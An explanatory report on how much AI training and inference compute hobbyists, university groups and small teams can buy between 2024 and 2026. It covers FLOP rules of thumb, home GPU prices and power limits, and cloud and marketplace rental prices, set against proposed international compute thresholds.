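# How much AI compute individuals and small groups can buy, 2024–2026

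## How is AI compute measured, and how do dollars turn into FLOP?

AI compute is the arithmetic that computers perform to build and run AI models. Its usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The largest AI companies buy compute by the data centre. Smaller buyers, from a hobbyist with $1,000 to a small funded team with $10 million, own a graphics card, rent one by the hour or pool machines with other people.

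People disagree about whether dangerous AI could come from outside the large companies, and the answer depends partly on how much compute those sums buy. If building it takes a data centre, governments need to watch only a few firms, but if a few rented machines are enough, it could be built anywhere. Proposals for international limits set them in FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed size, with thresholds between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

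### GPUs, training and inference

A GPU, or graphics processor, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed early GPUs to draw video games. Since the 2010s, GPUs have come to resemble dedicated machines for multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers), according to *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google engineers. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in a modern AI model. The H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU and the usual yardstick for AI compute, has 132 processing units attached to a block of fast memory.

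A language model is essentially a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the parameters. The computer feeds text through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual token, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for billions or trillions of tokens. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model.

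The size of a training run is a total, measured in FLOP. The speed of a chip is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The total does not depend on which chips did the work or what they cost that month. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives four reasons regulators find the total useful: models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, developers can estimate the figure before a run begins, outsiders can check it against hardware records, and it tracks cost. The study also warns that the link between compute and capability has weakened, because better algorithms get more out of each operation every year and techniques applied after the main training phase can add a good deal of ability for little extra compute. A given number of FLOP therefore produces a better model in 2026 than it did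 in 2024.

### Two rules of thumb

Counting every operation in a training run would be tedious, and almost nobody does it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the shortcuts that the field still uses:

- inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens
- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or about 4 per parameter, bringing the total to about 6 per parameter for each token.

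A small project from October 2026 illustrates both. *Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes five Romanian language models that a single author trained on four H100s at a physics institute near Bucharest. The largest has 5.9 billion parameters and was trained on 131 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 5.9×10^9 × 1.31×10^11, or about 4.7×10^21 FLOP; Rotaru reports 4.8×10^21. After training, each token the model reads or writes takes 2 × 5.9×10^9, or about 1.2×10^10 FLOP, so writing a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.2×10^13. The training run therefore used as much compute as about 390 million such answers.

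The distinction between active and total parameters matters because many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Beam, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the American company Reflection AI, has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its main training phase covered 23.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP with active parameters. Using the total parameter count would give a figure about 21 times too high.

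Both rules leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the text, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model, Erben and colleagues found that the omission changes the total by only about 6%. The difference is larger for small models. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts 5.8×10^10 FLOP per training token for a model of 8 billion parameters that reads passages of 8,192 tokens, while the short rule gives 4.8×10^10. An error of about a fifth is tolerable for most purposes. The European Commission (2025) accepts estimates within 30% in its guidelines for companies that must report their training compute.

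### From dollars to FLOP

To put a price on a training run, one needs to know how fast the chip works in practice and what an hour of it costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours, and a GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes to useful training work. No run gets near 100%, because parts of the chip sit idle while waiting for data from memory or other chips, or for earlier calculations to finish.

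For the H100 the peak is 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s. Nvidia advertises twice that, 1,979 trillion operations per second, but Nvidia's datasheet adds in a footnote that the figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips the zeros in specially thinned-out matrices. Ordinary training gets no benefit from it. At 35% utilisation, one H100 then delivers

9.89×10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600 ≈ 1.25×10^18 FLOP per hour,

and at $3 an hour a dollar buys about 4.2×10^17 FLOP. This is the reference rate for all the conversions that follow.

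Both assumptions are open to dispute. Denain and Wu put utilisation at 15–35%, which would make 35% optimistic, but they were estimating the cost of runs on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links. For large training runs in general, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the methods behind its model database, gives 30–50%, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s. The price is on the high side for a big customer. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3, and Epoch AI, in estimating the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, put the general trend at about $2. Small customers have less bargaining power, and rental prices in 2026 need separate treatment. The table gives FLOP per dollar, in units of 10^17, for other utilisation rates and prices.

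| Utilisation | $1.50 an hour | $3 an hour | $6 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 35% | 8.3 | **4.2** | 2.1 |
| 50% | 11.9 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

The result varies about 13-fold between the worst case and the best. The sizes of AI training runs differ by factors of thousands and millions, so the reference rate is accurate enough to place a budget on that scale, but not to decide whether a particular run crossed a legal threshold. For example, the European Commission calculates the compute behind a model whose developer reported 370,000 H100-hours. It assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5×10^23 FLOP, but at 35% the same hours would give 4.6×10^23.

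The Romanian project provides a small-scale check on the reference rate. Rotaru reports 9.06×10^21 FLOP in 5,682 H100-hours for all five models together, or about 45% utilisation. At $3 an hour, those hours would have cost about $17,000, compared with about $22,000 at the reference rate. Utilisation was 48–52% for the three middle models and 42% for the largest, but only 12% for the smallest, which has 160 million parameters. Fixed overheads, such as launching each calculation and keeping the four chips in step, took up most of the smallest model's training time. A beginner who trains a tiny model on expensive hardware may get a third of the reference rate or less.

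The formula also covers only the cost of a run that works the first time. Experiments and failed attempts cost extra, and at the three companies Denain and Wu examined, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of research compute spending.

### Number precision

Computers can store a decimal number in more or fewer bits. Sixteen bits (two bytes) has been the standard for training. Numbers stored in 8 or 4 bits are less precise, but they take up less memory and the chip processes them faster. An H100 works twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Its successor, the B200, doubles its own 8-bit speed at 4 bits, to about 9×10^15 FLOP/s according to How To Scale Your Model. Running a finished model at 8 or 4 bits is common. Training at low precision is harder because rounding errors can build up and spoil the run, but developers have trained large models at 8 bits and researchers are working on 4.

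Epoch AI and the European Commission both count a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A team that trains successfully at 8 bits can therefore, in theory, get up to twice as many FLOP per dollar as the reference rate, which is based on 16-bit operations. This makes the reference rate a somewhat conservative estimate for skilled teams with recent chips.

### Memory and links

Two machines with the same FLOP/s may suit different jobs. Memory size is the most basic limit, because a model has to fit in memory to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. The 5.9-billion-parameter Romanian model needs 12 gigabytes at 16 bits and fits easily. Beam needs about 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits, or thirteen H100s, and still needs four at 4 bits. It needs this much memory even though it does only as much arithmetic per token as a model one-twentieth its size. Training needs more memory than inference because it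 must also store the corrections to the parameters and many intermediate results.

Memory speed matters most for inference. To generate one token, the chip has to read every active parameter from memory. For the Romanian model on an H100, which reads 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes about 3.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.012 milliseconds. One person chatting with the model therefore uses about 1/300 of the chip's computing power. Companies use more of it by serving hundreds of users together, so that each read of the parameters serves all of them. Someone running a model alone at home can't do this, so for them a graphics card's memory speed is a better guide to its performance than its FLOP/s.

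Training also depends on the links between chips, because GPUs that train one model together must constantly exchange results. Inside a standard server of eight H100s, each chip can send 450 gigabytes per second to its neighbours. Traffic to other servers is much slower, because all eight chips share 400 gigabytes per second, or 50 each. A fast home internet connection, at one gigabit per second, carries only an eighth of a gigabyte per second. Hundreds of GPUs in hundreds of homes may therefore match the FLOP/s of a small data centre but still be unable to train a model in the ordinary way.

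Memory and links also account for much of the price of data-centre chips. The *Report on frontier model training*, an older analysis, noted that Nvidia's best gaming card had more processing power for AI than the chip that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, at a tenth of the price, but said Nvidia's near-monopoly might explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in May 2026. Cheap FLOP are therefore easy to find for jobs small enough to fit on a gaming card.

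### Five budgets

The table shows five budgets, each ten times the last, ranging from a hobbyist's to a small company's. The right-hand columns assume the buyer spends the whole budget on H100 time at the reference rate.

| Budget | Typical buyer | H100-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | A hobbyist paying out of pocket | 330 | 4.2×10^20 |
| $10,000 | A committed amateur, or a student with a small grant | 3,300 | 4.2×10^21 |
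| $100,000 | A university group or a wealthy individual | 33,000 | 4.2×10^22 |
| $1 million | A start-up with its first outside investment | 330,000 | 4.2×10^23 |
| $10 million | A small, well-funded team | 3.3 million | 4.2×10^24 |

$10,000 pays for one eight-GPU server for about 17 days, and $10 million pays for about 4,000 GPUs for a little over a month. Because the steps are a factor of ten apart, even the least favourable cell in the earlier table moves a buyer down by less than one step.

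The strictest proposed international limit falls well inside this range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require official approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit those above 10^24. At the reference rate, runs at those thresholds cost about $24,000 and $2.4 million. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 to buy in 2025, and at 35% utilisation they would perform 10^22 FLOP in three weeks.

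## How much compute can one person own at home?

An RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, performs about 2.3×10^21 FLOP in a year of non-stop training, a fifth as much as an H100. Renting that much compute at the reference rate would cost about $5,500. The card launched in January 2025 at $1,999, so a buyer who kept it busy recovered the price in less than six months. By November 2026, the cheapest one at Newegg, a large American retailer, cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. A buyer at that price would need about a year and a half to recover it.

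### The machines

Home buyers can choose between graphics cards, which are fast but have limited memory, and small desktop computers whose main and graphics processors share one large pool of memory.

| Machine | Peak 16-bit speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory speed | Power | Launch price | Late-2026 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 71 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 350 W | $1,499 | above $1,499, used |
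| RTX 4090 (2022) | 165 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 450 W | $1,599 | mostly used |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 210 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W | $1,999 | $6,599 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (2025) | 504 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 600 W | about $8,500 | – |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (2025) | about 125 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 240 W | $3,999 | – |
| AMD Strix Halo desktop (2025) | about 59 | up to 128 GB | 256 GB/s | about 120 W | about $2,000 | – |
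| Apple Mac Studio, M3 Ultra (2025) | about 28 | 96–512 GB | 819 GB/s | about 270 W | $3,999–$9,499 | – |

The dashes appear because the price trackers follow only gaming cards. The used price of the 3090 rests on a remark by Ahmad Osman in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) that the cards were selling above their original price. Osman runs a company that sells software for local AI.

The 5090 and the PRO 6000, a workstation card, use the same chip design, but the PRO 6000 is 2.4 times as fast at the arithmetic that training needs. It has a few more working units and a higher clock speed, but most of the gap comes from the 5090 slowing down when it keeps totals in 32 bits. Multiplying matrices involves adding up long runs of products, and training normally keeps the running total in 32 bits so that rounding errors stay small. Nvidia's specifications show that the 5090 does this at half the speed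 it reaches with a 16-bit total, while the PRO 6000 runs at full speed with either. The 3,352 trillion operations per second listed for the 5090 is a poor guide to training speed because it counts 4-bit operations with sparsity and is 16 times the speed available for ordinary 16-bit training.

Gaming cards used to be the cheap way to buy FLOP. At launch prices, a dollar spent on a 5090 bought 3.3 times as much speed as a dollar spent on an H100, which cost about $31,000 in 2025. The 5090 has lost that advantage now that it costs $6,599. The PRO 6000 has three times the 5090's memory and offers more speed per dollar than the 5090 at any price below about $15,900.

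The shared-memory desktops are suited to inference. Apple publishes no 16-bit speed for the Mac Studio, but an estimate from its core count and clock speed puts it at about an eighth of a 5090's, too slow for serious training. The 512 GB version can hold all of Beam, the 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, at 4 bits per parameter. Generating each token requires reading Beam's active parameters, which take up about 12 GB at that precision, so the Mac's memory speed allows at most 70 tokens a second. The DGX Spark and Strix Halo machines have too little memory for Beam. They can hold models of up to about 200 billion parameters at 4 bits, but they read memory at less than a sixth of the 5090's speed.

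### Prices and stock from 2024 to 2026

The RTX 4090 was the fastest gaming card in 2024. Nvidia has since stopped making it, and Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) warns that any 4090 still on sale may well be second-hand or have spent years mining cryptocurrency. The RTX 5090 was scarce at first, but its price had fallen to $2,250 by September 2025. Card prices overall were lowest that November, according to the hardware site TechSpot (2026), which records the cheapest model in stock in each of ten countries.

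AI data centres then ordered so much memory that it ran short, and prices rose for other buyers, including graphics card makers. TechSpot found that the cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States cost $3,500 in February 2026, $3,980 in July and $4,900 in August. The August price was 145% above the launch price, and the average increase across the ten countries was 136%.

Memory costs explain the price rise for most cards but not for the 5090. TechSpot had estimated that a tripling of memory prices would add at least $250 to a 16 GB Nvidia card and roughly $200 to a 12 GB one. By August, two of the three 16 GB models cost about $300 more than at launch, the 12 GB model $250 more, and the 8 GB models $120 to $150 more, or close to $19 per gigabyte. At that rate, the 5090's 32 GB would have added about $600, but its price had risen by $2,900. TechSpot attributes the high price largely to the card's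 AI performance and 32 GB of memory, which effectively make it a workstation card. Limited supply may also contribute, since Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia is said to allocate memory to the products that earn the most per gigabyte.

In the autumn the 5090 became hard to find as well as expensive. It disappeared from American online shops in September, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* found third-party sellers asking as much as $9,500. In October Jeff Fisher, who runs Nvidia's gaming business, denied rumours that the card had been discontinued but admitted that supply was "somewhat constrained" (Lilly, 2026, *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?*). On 8 November TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* found a single card at Amazon for $7,680 and complete computers from about $9,000 to $13,500. A week later Newegg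 had 21 models in stock. A determined buyer could therefore get a 5090 in late 2026, though at more than three times the launch price. One private reseller listed more than 40 cards at over $6,600 each and apparently sold them quickly (Ferreira, 2026, *Canadian scalper places 40+ Nvidia RTX 5090s on Facebook Marketplace*).

Cheaper cards have also gone up in price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2 November 2026) reports that prices across the whole range rose 35% in three months. In August, a hobbyist with $1,000 could still buy a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, but it cost $730, up from $429 at launch.

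Reports in November pointed to further increases. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨* (2026), on a Chinese technology site, said Gigabyte and Asus had raised the cost price of the RTX 5080 and other models from that month. The site's disclaimer says an AI model wrote the item, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it fits what happened to both brands in the summer. Liu (2026), in *More GPU price hikes loom for Asia as Japanese distributor warns*, reported that a Japanese distributor warned in August of increases of 20% to 40% on new orders of Gigabyte cards. The same month, Nvidia's marketplace cancelled a buyer's $4,429 order for an Asus 5090 and the price rose by $500, according to Tom's Hardware's *$4,429 order for a ROG Astral RTX 5090 cancelled by Nvidia*. Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, cited a Chinese trade report that Colorful would also raise prices,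 adding $380 to $450 to its RTX 5080 and $330 to $500 to its Chinese-market version of the 5090.

### Owning against renting

The yearly output of a 5090 follows from its peak speed and the 35% utilisation in the reference rate:

2.095×10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600 × 8,760 ≈ 2.3×10^21 FLOP

Per hour that is 2.6×10^17 FLOP, which would cost about $0.63 as rented H100 time. The owner pays for electricity instead. The card draws up to 575 watts and the rest of the computer perhaps 125, so the machine uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours each hour. At $0.18 per kilowatt-hour, a typical American household rate, that comes to about $0.13 an hour, or $1,100 a year. Each hour of use therefore saves about $0.50, and the break-even point is

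hours = purchase price ÷ (rental value per hour − electricity per hour)

| Purchase | Price | Hours to break even | If it never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card at launch, January 2025 | $1,999 | 4,000 | 5½ months |
| Cheapest card, September 2025 | $2,250 | 4,500 | 6 months |
| Cheapest card, August 2026 | $4,900 | 9,700 | 13 months |
| Cheapest card, November 2026 | $6,599 | 13,100 | 18 months |
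| Complete computer, November 2026 | $9,000 | 17,900 | 2 years |

Few people keep a card busy day and night. Someone who uses it for four hours a day would need nine years to reach the break-even point of 13,100 hours, and the card would be long out of date by then. On cost alone, a 5090 at late-2026 prices suits people with a constant supply of work, while occasional users are better off renting. The PRO 6000 does 2.4 times the work for about the same electricity, so at its launch price it would break even after about 6,100 hours, or a little over eight months of continuous use.

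The break-even point is sensitive to the rental price. If an H100 costs $2 an hour instead of $3, the November figure rises from 13,100 hours to 22,400, and at $6 it drops to 5,800. For jobs that fit on a 5090, renting one for less than $0.63 an hour is a better deal than renting an H100. Electricity matters less, but a price of $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, which some European households pay, raises the break-even point to 18,900 hours.

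Resale currently shortens the time a card takes to break even. Someone who can sell the card for half of what they paid needs only about 6,500 hours of use, and in a shortage it may sell for more than half. Murtaza (2026) reported in September, in *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay*, that used card prices on eBay had risen 5.7% in six weeks, with the RTX 5080 up 27%. But a buyer who counts on high resale prices is betting that memory stays scarce, and whoever buys at the peak stands to lose the most when the shortage ends.

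The sum leaves out other reasons to own a card. The owner needs no account with a cloud company, can keep private data at home and can't lose access when rental capacity runs out.

### Power and heat

A standard American household circuit supplies 15 amps at 120 volts, or 1,800 watts. The usual safety rule for equipment that runs for hours is to stay below 80% of that, or 1,440 watts. Two 5090s and their computer come close to the limit. Osman keeps eight RTX 3090s at home, which would draw 2,800 watts at full power, so a setup like that needs a second circuit or a cap on each card's power. European circuits run at about 230 volts and typically carry twice as much power.

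Buyers with more money can run much more compute from one socket. The Max-Q version of the PRO 6000 draws 300 watts instead of 600 and keeps 87% of the speed, according to Nvidia. Four of them fit within 1,440 watts if the rest of the computer uses little power. Together they have 384 GB of memory and about 1.8 times the peak speed of an H100, for about $34,000 if each costs as much as the full-power card did at launch. At 35% utilisation they would take a little over six months to reach 10^22 FLOP, the size at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require official approval. A single 5090 would take more than four years.

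Almost all of that electricity turns into heat. One 5090 computer at full load warms a room about as much as a small electric heater left on all the time. In summer the owner may also have to pay for air conditioning, and four cards in a bedroom would be hard to live with.

### Links and memory

The 4090 and 5090 lack NVLink, the fast connection that Nvidia builds into its data-centre chips. They exchange data through the computer's ordinary expansion slots, which on a 5090 carry at most about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second to other H100s over NVLink. In many home computers, adding a second card also halves the bandwidth available to each. The older 3090 accepts an NVLink bridge, but the bridge joins only two cards and is far slower than the H100's links.

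How much this slows training depends on whether the model fits on one card. If it does, each card can keep a full copy, work on different text and swap corrections only once per training step. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, two 5090s would take about 30 seconds to compute a step of half a million tokens and a fraction of a second to exchange about 3 gigabytes of corrections. If the model is too big for one card, the owner has to split it between cards, which must then pass intermediate results back and forth throughout each step. Slow links can leave the cards idle much of the time.

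Memory is therefore the tighter limit. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its correction, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages that steady the updates. A 5090 can therefore train at most 2 billion parameters and a PRO 6000 at most 6 billion, with no room left for intermediate results. Rotaru's largest Romanian model, with 5.9 billion parameters, would take up 94 of the PRO 6000's 96 gigabytes. Programmers can fit larger models by storing the running averages in fewer bits or moving them to the computer's main memory, though this usually reduces speed or precision. Adapting a finished model takes much less memory than training a new one, because the owner can freeze the original parameters and train a small add-on.

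No such technique would let one person train a model like Beam at home. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model would fill the memory of about 250 RTX 5090s, which would cost $1.65 million at the November price. The arithmetic for its main training phase would take a single card about 1,400 years.

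## What does rented compute cost, and can a small customer get it?

In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 for an hour cost $2.74 in completed deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The reference rate of $3 falls between the two. Nvidia's newer chips cost two to four times as much per hour.

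Customers who can afford to rent GPUs cannot always get them. On-demand GPUs had sold out by the spring of 2026, and in December buyers of large clusters still could not get enough. The number of GPUs a customer needs in one place therefore matters as much as the budget.

### Four ways to rent

Hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) charge the most. Keenable's *Published H100 rates span $1.80 to $12.29 per GPU-hour* (2026), a comparison of 18 providers at the end of August, lists hyperscaler prices of $10.34 to $12.29 per GPU-hour. Taking data out costs extra, about $0.09 a gigabyte at Amazon. Small customers also face quotas on the number of GPUs an account may use. A new account's quota for the fastest chips is usually zero, so the customer has to apply for an increase. The company can take days to answer, and it can refuse. Even an approved customer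 may find no machine free, and hyperscalers rent many of their H100s only in servers of eight. Start-ups often put up with this because hyperscalers give young companies free credits, sometimes worth $100,000 or more.

Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius. Keenable found H100s at $1.80 to $3.90 an hour at neoclouds and marketplaces. At many neoclouds, a customer can sign up with a payment card, start one GPU or a server of eight within minutes, and stop at any time. The machines are in professional data centres, so they fail less often than a computer rented from a stranger. However, *The Great GPU Shortage*, an early 2026 report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that providers rarely change their fixed on-demand prices, so GPUs sell out when demand rises. By then, some of the largest neoclouds had stopped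 renting out single servers, though Lambda and RunPod still kept considerable capacity for short rentals.

Marketplaces let independent owners rent out their GPUs through one site. They have the lowest prices and the smallest minimum order (a single gaming card for an hour), but machine quality varies widely.

Under a fixed-term contract, the customer commits to renting a number of GPUs for three months to five years. Most GPU rental by value takes this form, at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis reports that sellers typically want 25% in advance. In March 2026 a one-year contract cost about $2.35 per H100-hour, so eight H100s for a year came to $165,000, with $41,000 due at the start. The customer owes the rest even if the GPUs sit unused. Compared with on-demand rental at $3 per H100-hour, the contract saves money only if the customer uses the GPUs more than 78% of the time.

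Some long contracts cost more than on-demand rental because companies were paying extra to be sure of having GPUs later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported this in April, citing a forward curve (a chart of expected future prices) from the data company Silicon Data.

### How a marketplace matches hosts and renters

On Vast.ai, one of the best-known marketplaces, a rental goes through these steps:

1. The owner of a machine, called the host, installs Vast.ai's software. The host sets an hourly price per GPU, separate prices for storage and internet traffic, and a date until which the offer stands.
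2. The software measures the machine's speed and internet connection. Vast.ai also tracks how often the machine drops offline and publishes the result as a reliability score.
3. The renter pays a few dollars of credit into an account, filters the offers by card, price, location and reliability, and picks one.
4. The host's machine downloads a container, a package that holds the renter's software and keeps it separate from the rest of the computer. The renter then logs in over the internet.
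5. Vast.ai deducts the cost from the renter's credit as the machine runs, keeps a commission and pays the host. If the credit runs out, the machine stops.

Renters who accept interruptions can bid for a machine instead of paying the host's full price. The highest bidder's job runs, and the others pause until the price drops or their renters bid more. RunPod's community tier is simpler. RunPod vets the hosts, lists an hourly price for each type of card, and assigns a machine once the customer picks a card. Its interruptible rentals can end with a few seconds' warning.

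Keenable's *The cheapest effective H100 is $0.80/GPU-hour* found its lowest price, $0.80 per GPU-hour, for an interruptible H100. The cheapest H100 without interruptions cost $0.99 per GPU-hour, from the provider Hyperbolic. At $0.80, a dollar buys almost four times as much compute as at the reference rate.

Interruptions reduce that saving. If a renter loses the machine four times a day, and each time loses 15 minutes of unsaved work and 10 minutes restarting, the lost time adds up to 7% of the day and raises the effective price from $0.80 to $0.86. A training run spread over eight separate machines has to stop whenever any one of them does. With 32 stops a day, it would lose more than half its time, and the effective price would be $1.80. Cheap interruptible GPUs therefore suit work that fits on one machine, or many small jobs that do not depend on each other.

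The host of a marketplace machine controls the hardware and could in principle copy the renter's data or model. Some hosts also have slow connections. At 100 megabits per second, a 100-gigabyte dataset takes more than two hours to transfer.

Marketplaces are also the main place to rent gaming cards. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, a site that collects offers from about 40 providers, showed these lowest prices in early September 2026:

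| Card | Lowest price per hour | FLOP per dollar, relative to the reference rate |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $0.039 | 5.5 times |
| RTX 4090 | $0.060 | 8 times |
| RTX 5090 | $0.138 | 4.6 times |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $0.293 | 5 times |

Few renters will pay so little. The same site listed an H100 for $0.158 an hour, which is hard to believe, and an American host who charges $0.138 for a 5090 has almost nothing left after paying for electricity. Even so, renting a gaming card can be far cheaper than buying one. At $0.28 an hour, twice the lowest offer, someone who bought a 5090 for $6,599 in November would have to use it non-stop for five years to recover the price.

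### The price of an H100-hour since 2023

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history back to 2023. The index combines prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces with contract surveys. The ranges cover the middle half of the prices SemiAnalysis collected.

| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
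| January–March 2024 | $5.78 | – | $2.50–3.10 |
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| July 2025 | $2.79 | $2.25–3.00 | $1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
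| April 2026 | – | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

H100s were scarce in 2023, and prices then fell for two years as Nvidia shipped more of them. In June 2025 Amazon cut its on-demand H100 price by about 44%, from $12.29 to $6.88. The composite index dropped by $0.55 around the same time. SemiAnalysis gives hyperscalers extra weight in the index, so Amazon's cut probably explains much of that drop. Amazon's list price hardly affects one-year contract prices, which fell by only about $0.10.

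The typical one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Most people in the business had expected rents to keep falling as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for inference, especially from coding agents, image and video generators and open-weight models. The memory shortage that made gaming cards more expensive also limited supply, because it raised the price of AI servers and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled purchases.

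The composite index hardly moved during this squeeze, at $2.82 in January, $2.83 in February and $2.80 in March, even though on-demand GPUs sold out over the same period. SemiAnalysis, which also helps AI companies find GPUs, asked providers for 64 H100s or H200s and found that half the providers were completely sold out. Customers who already held on-demand machines would not give them up, and some renters sublet parts of their clusters. On Amazon, people competed to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s.

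The autumn figures suggest that H100s became easier to get without becoming much cheaper. The mid-October price of $2.74 in completed deals was 4.6% higher than a month earlier, and the $3.53 median came from 36 current offers by 34 providers. Another measure was $2.95 on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

### Newer chips

Rents for newer chips rose much faster. Tunguz, a technology investor, reported that the B200 rental price on an index from the data company Ornn went from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April. By early December it had reached $8.92, almost four times the March price, according to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

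The table compares four data-centre chips. The August prices are medians of advertised rates that the research site AIMultiple collected from 69 providers, as quoted by Akash Network, which runs a GPU marketplace. The November prices are from EconoTimes. The two columns measure different things, so the lower November figure for the H100 does not show that its price fell.

| Chip | Memory | Advertised, August 2026 | Implied, 28 November 2026 | FLOP per dollar in November (10^17) |
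|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | $3.38 | $2.95 | 4.2 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $4.47 | $6.88 | 1.8 |
| B200 | 192 GB | $6.22 | $9.52 | 3.0 |
| B300 | 288 GB | $7.98 | $10.85 | 2.6 |

The last column assumes 35% utilisation at 16 bits. The H200 is no faster at arithmetic than the H100, yet it cost more than twice as much in November because renters were paying for its memory, which large models need. At 4 bits per parameter, the open-weight model Beam fits on one B300 for $10.85 an hour, while on H100s it would need four, for $11.80 an hour. The H100 is the better buy for training a model small enough for H100s, and SemiAnalysis also found that it could be the best value for training. Training at 8 bits does not change how the chips rank, and training at 4 bits, if a team could manage it, would bring gains only on the B200 and B300.

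GPU rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). Renting a GPU to run a model therefore became a worse deal compared with buying the model's output by the token from a company.

### Why the price indexes disagree

In early December 2026, an hour on a B200 cost $8.92 according to Ornn, $8.24 according to the new Platts index from S&P Global, and $6.62 according to SemiAnalysis. Ornn's figure had risen 40% in three months, and SemiAnalysis's had risen 20%. CF Benchmarks (2026) said it launched its own H100 index in July partly because there was no widely established reference price.

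Some price indexes record what providers advertise, and others record what customers pay. Ornn uses only completed trades, not advertised offers or surveys, according to its paper *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy*. Advertised prices are easier to collect, but providers are slow to update them and large customers negotiate lower ones. The $2.74 H100 index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so someone who rents one server without negotiating should expect to pay closer to the $3.53 median. EconoTimes doesn't name the publisher of either figure and warns that the two cover different periods.

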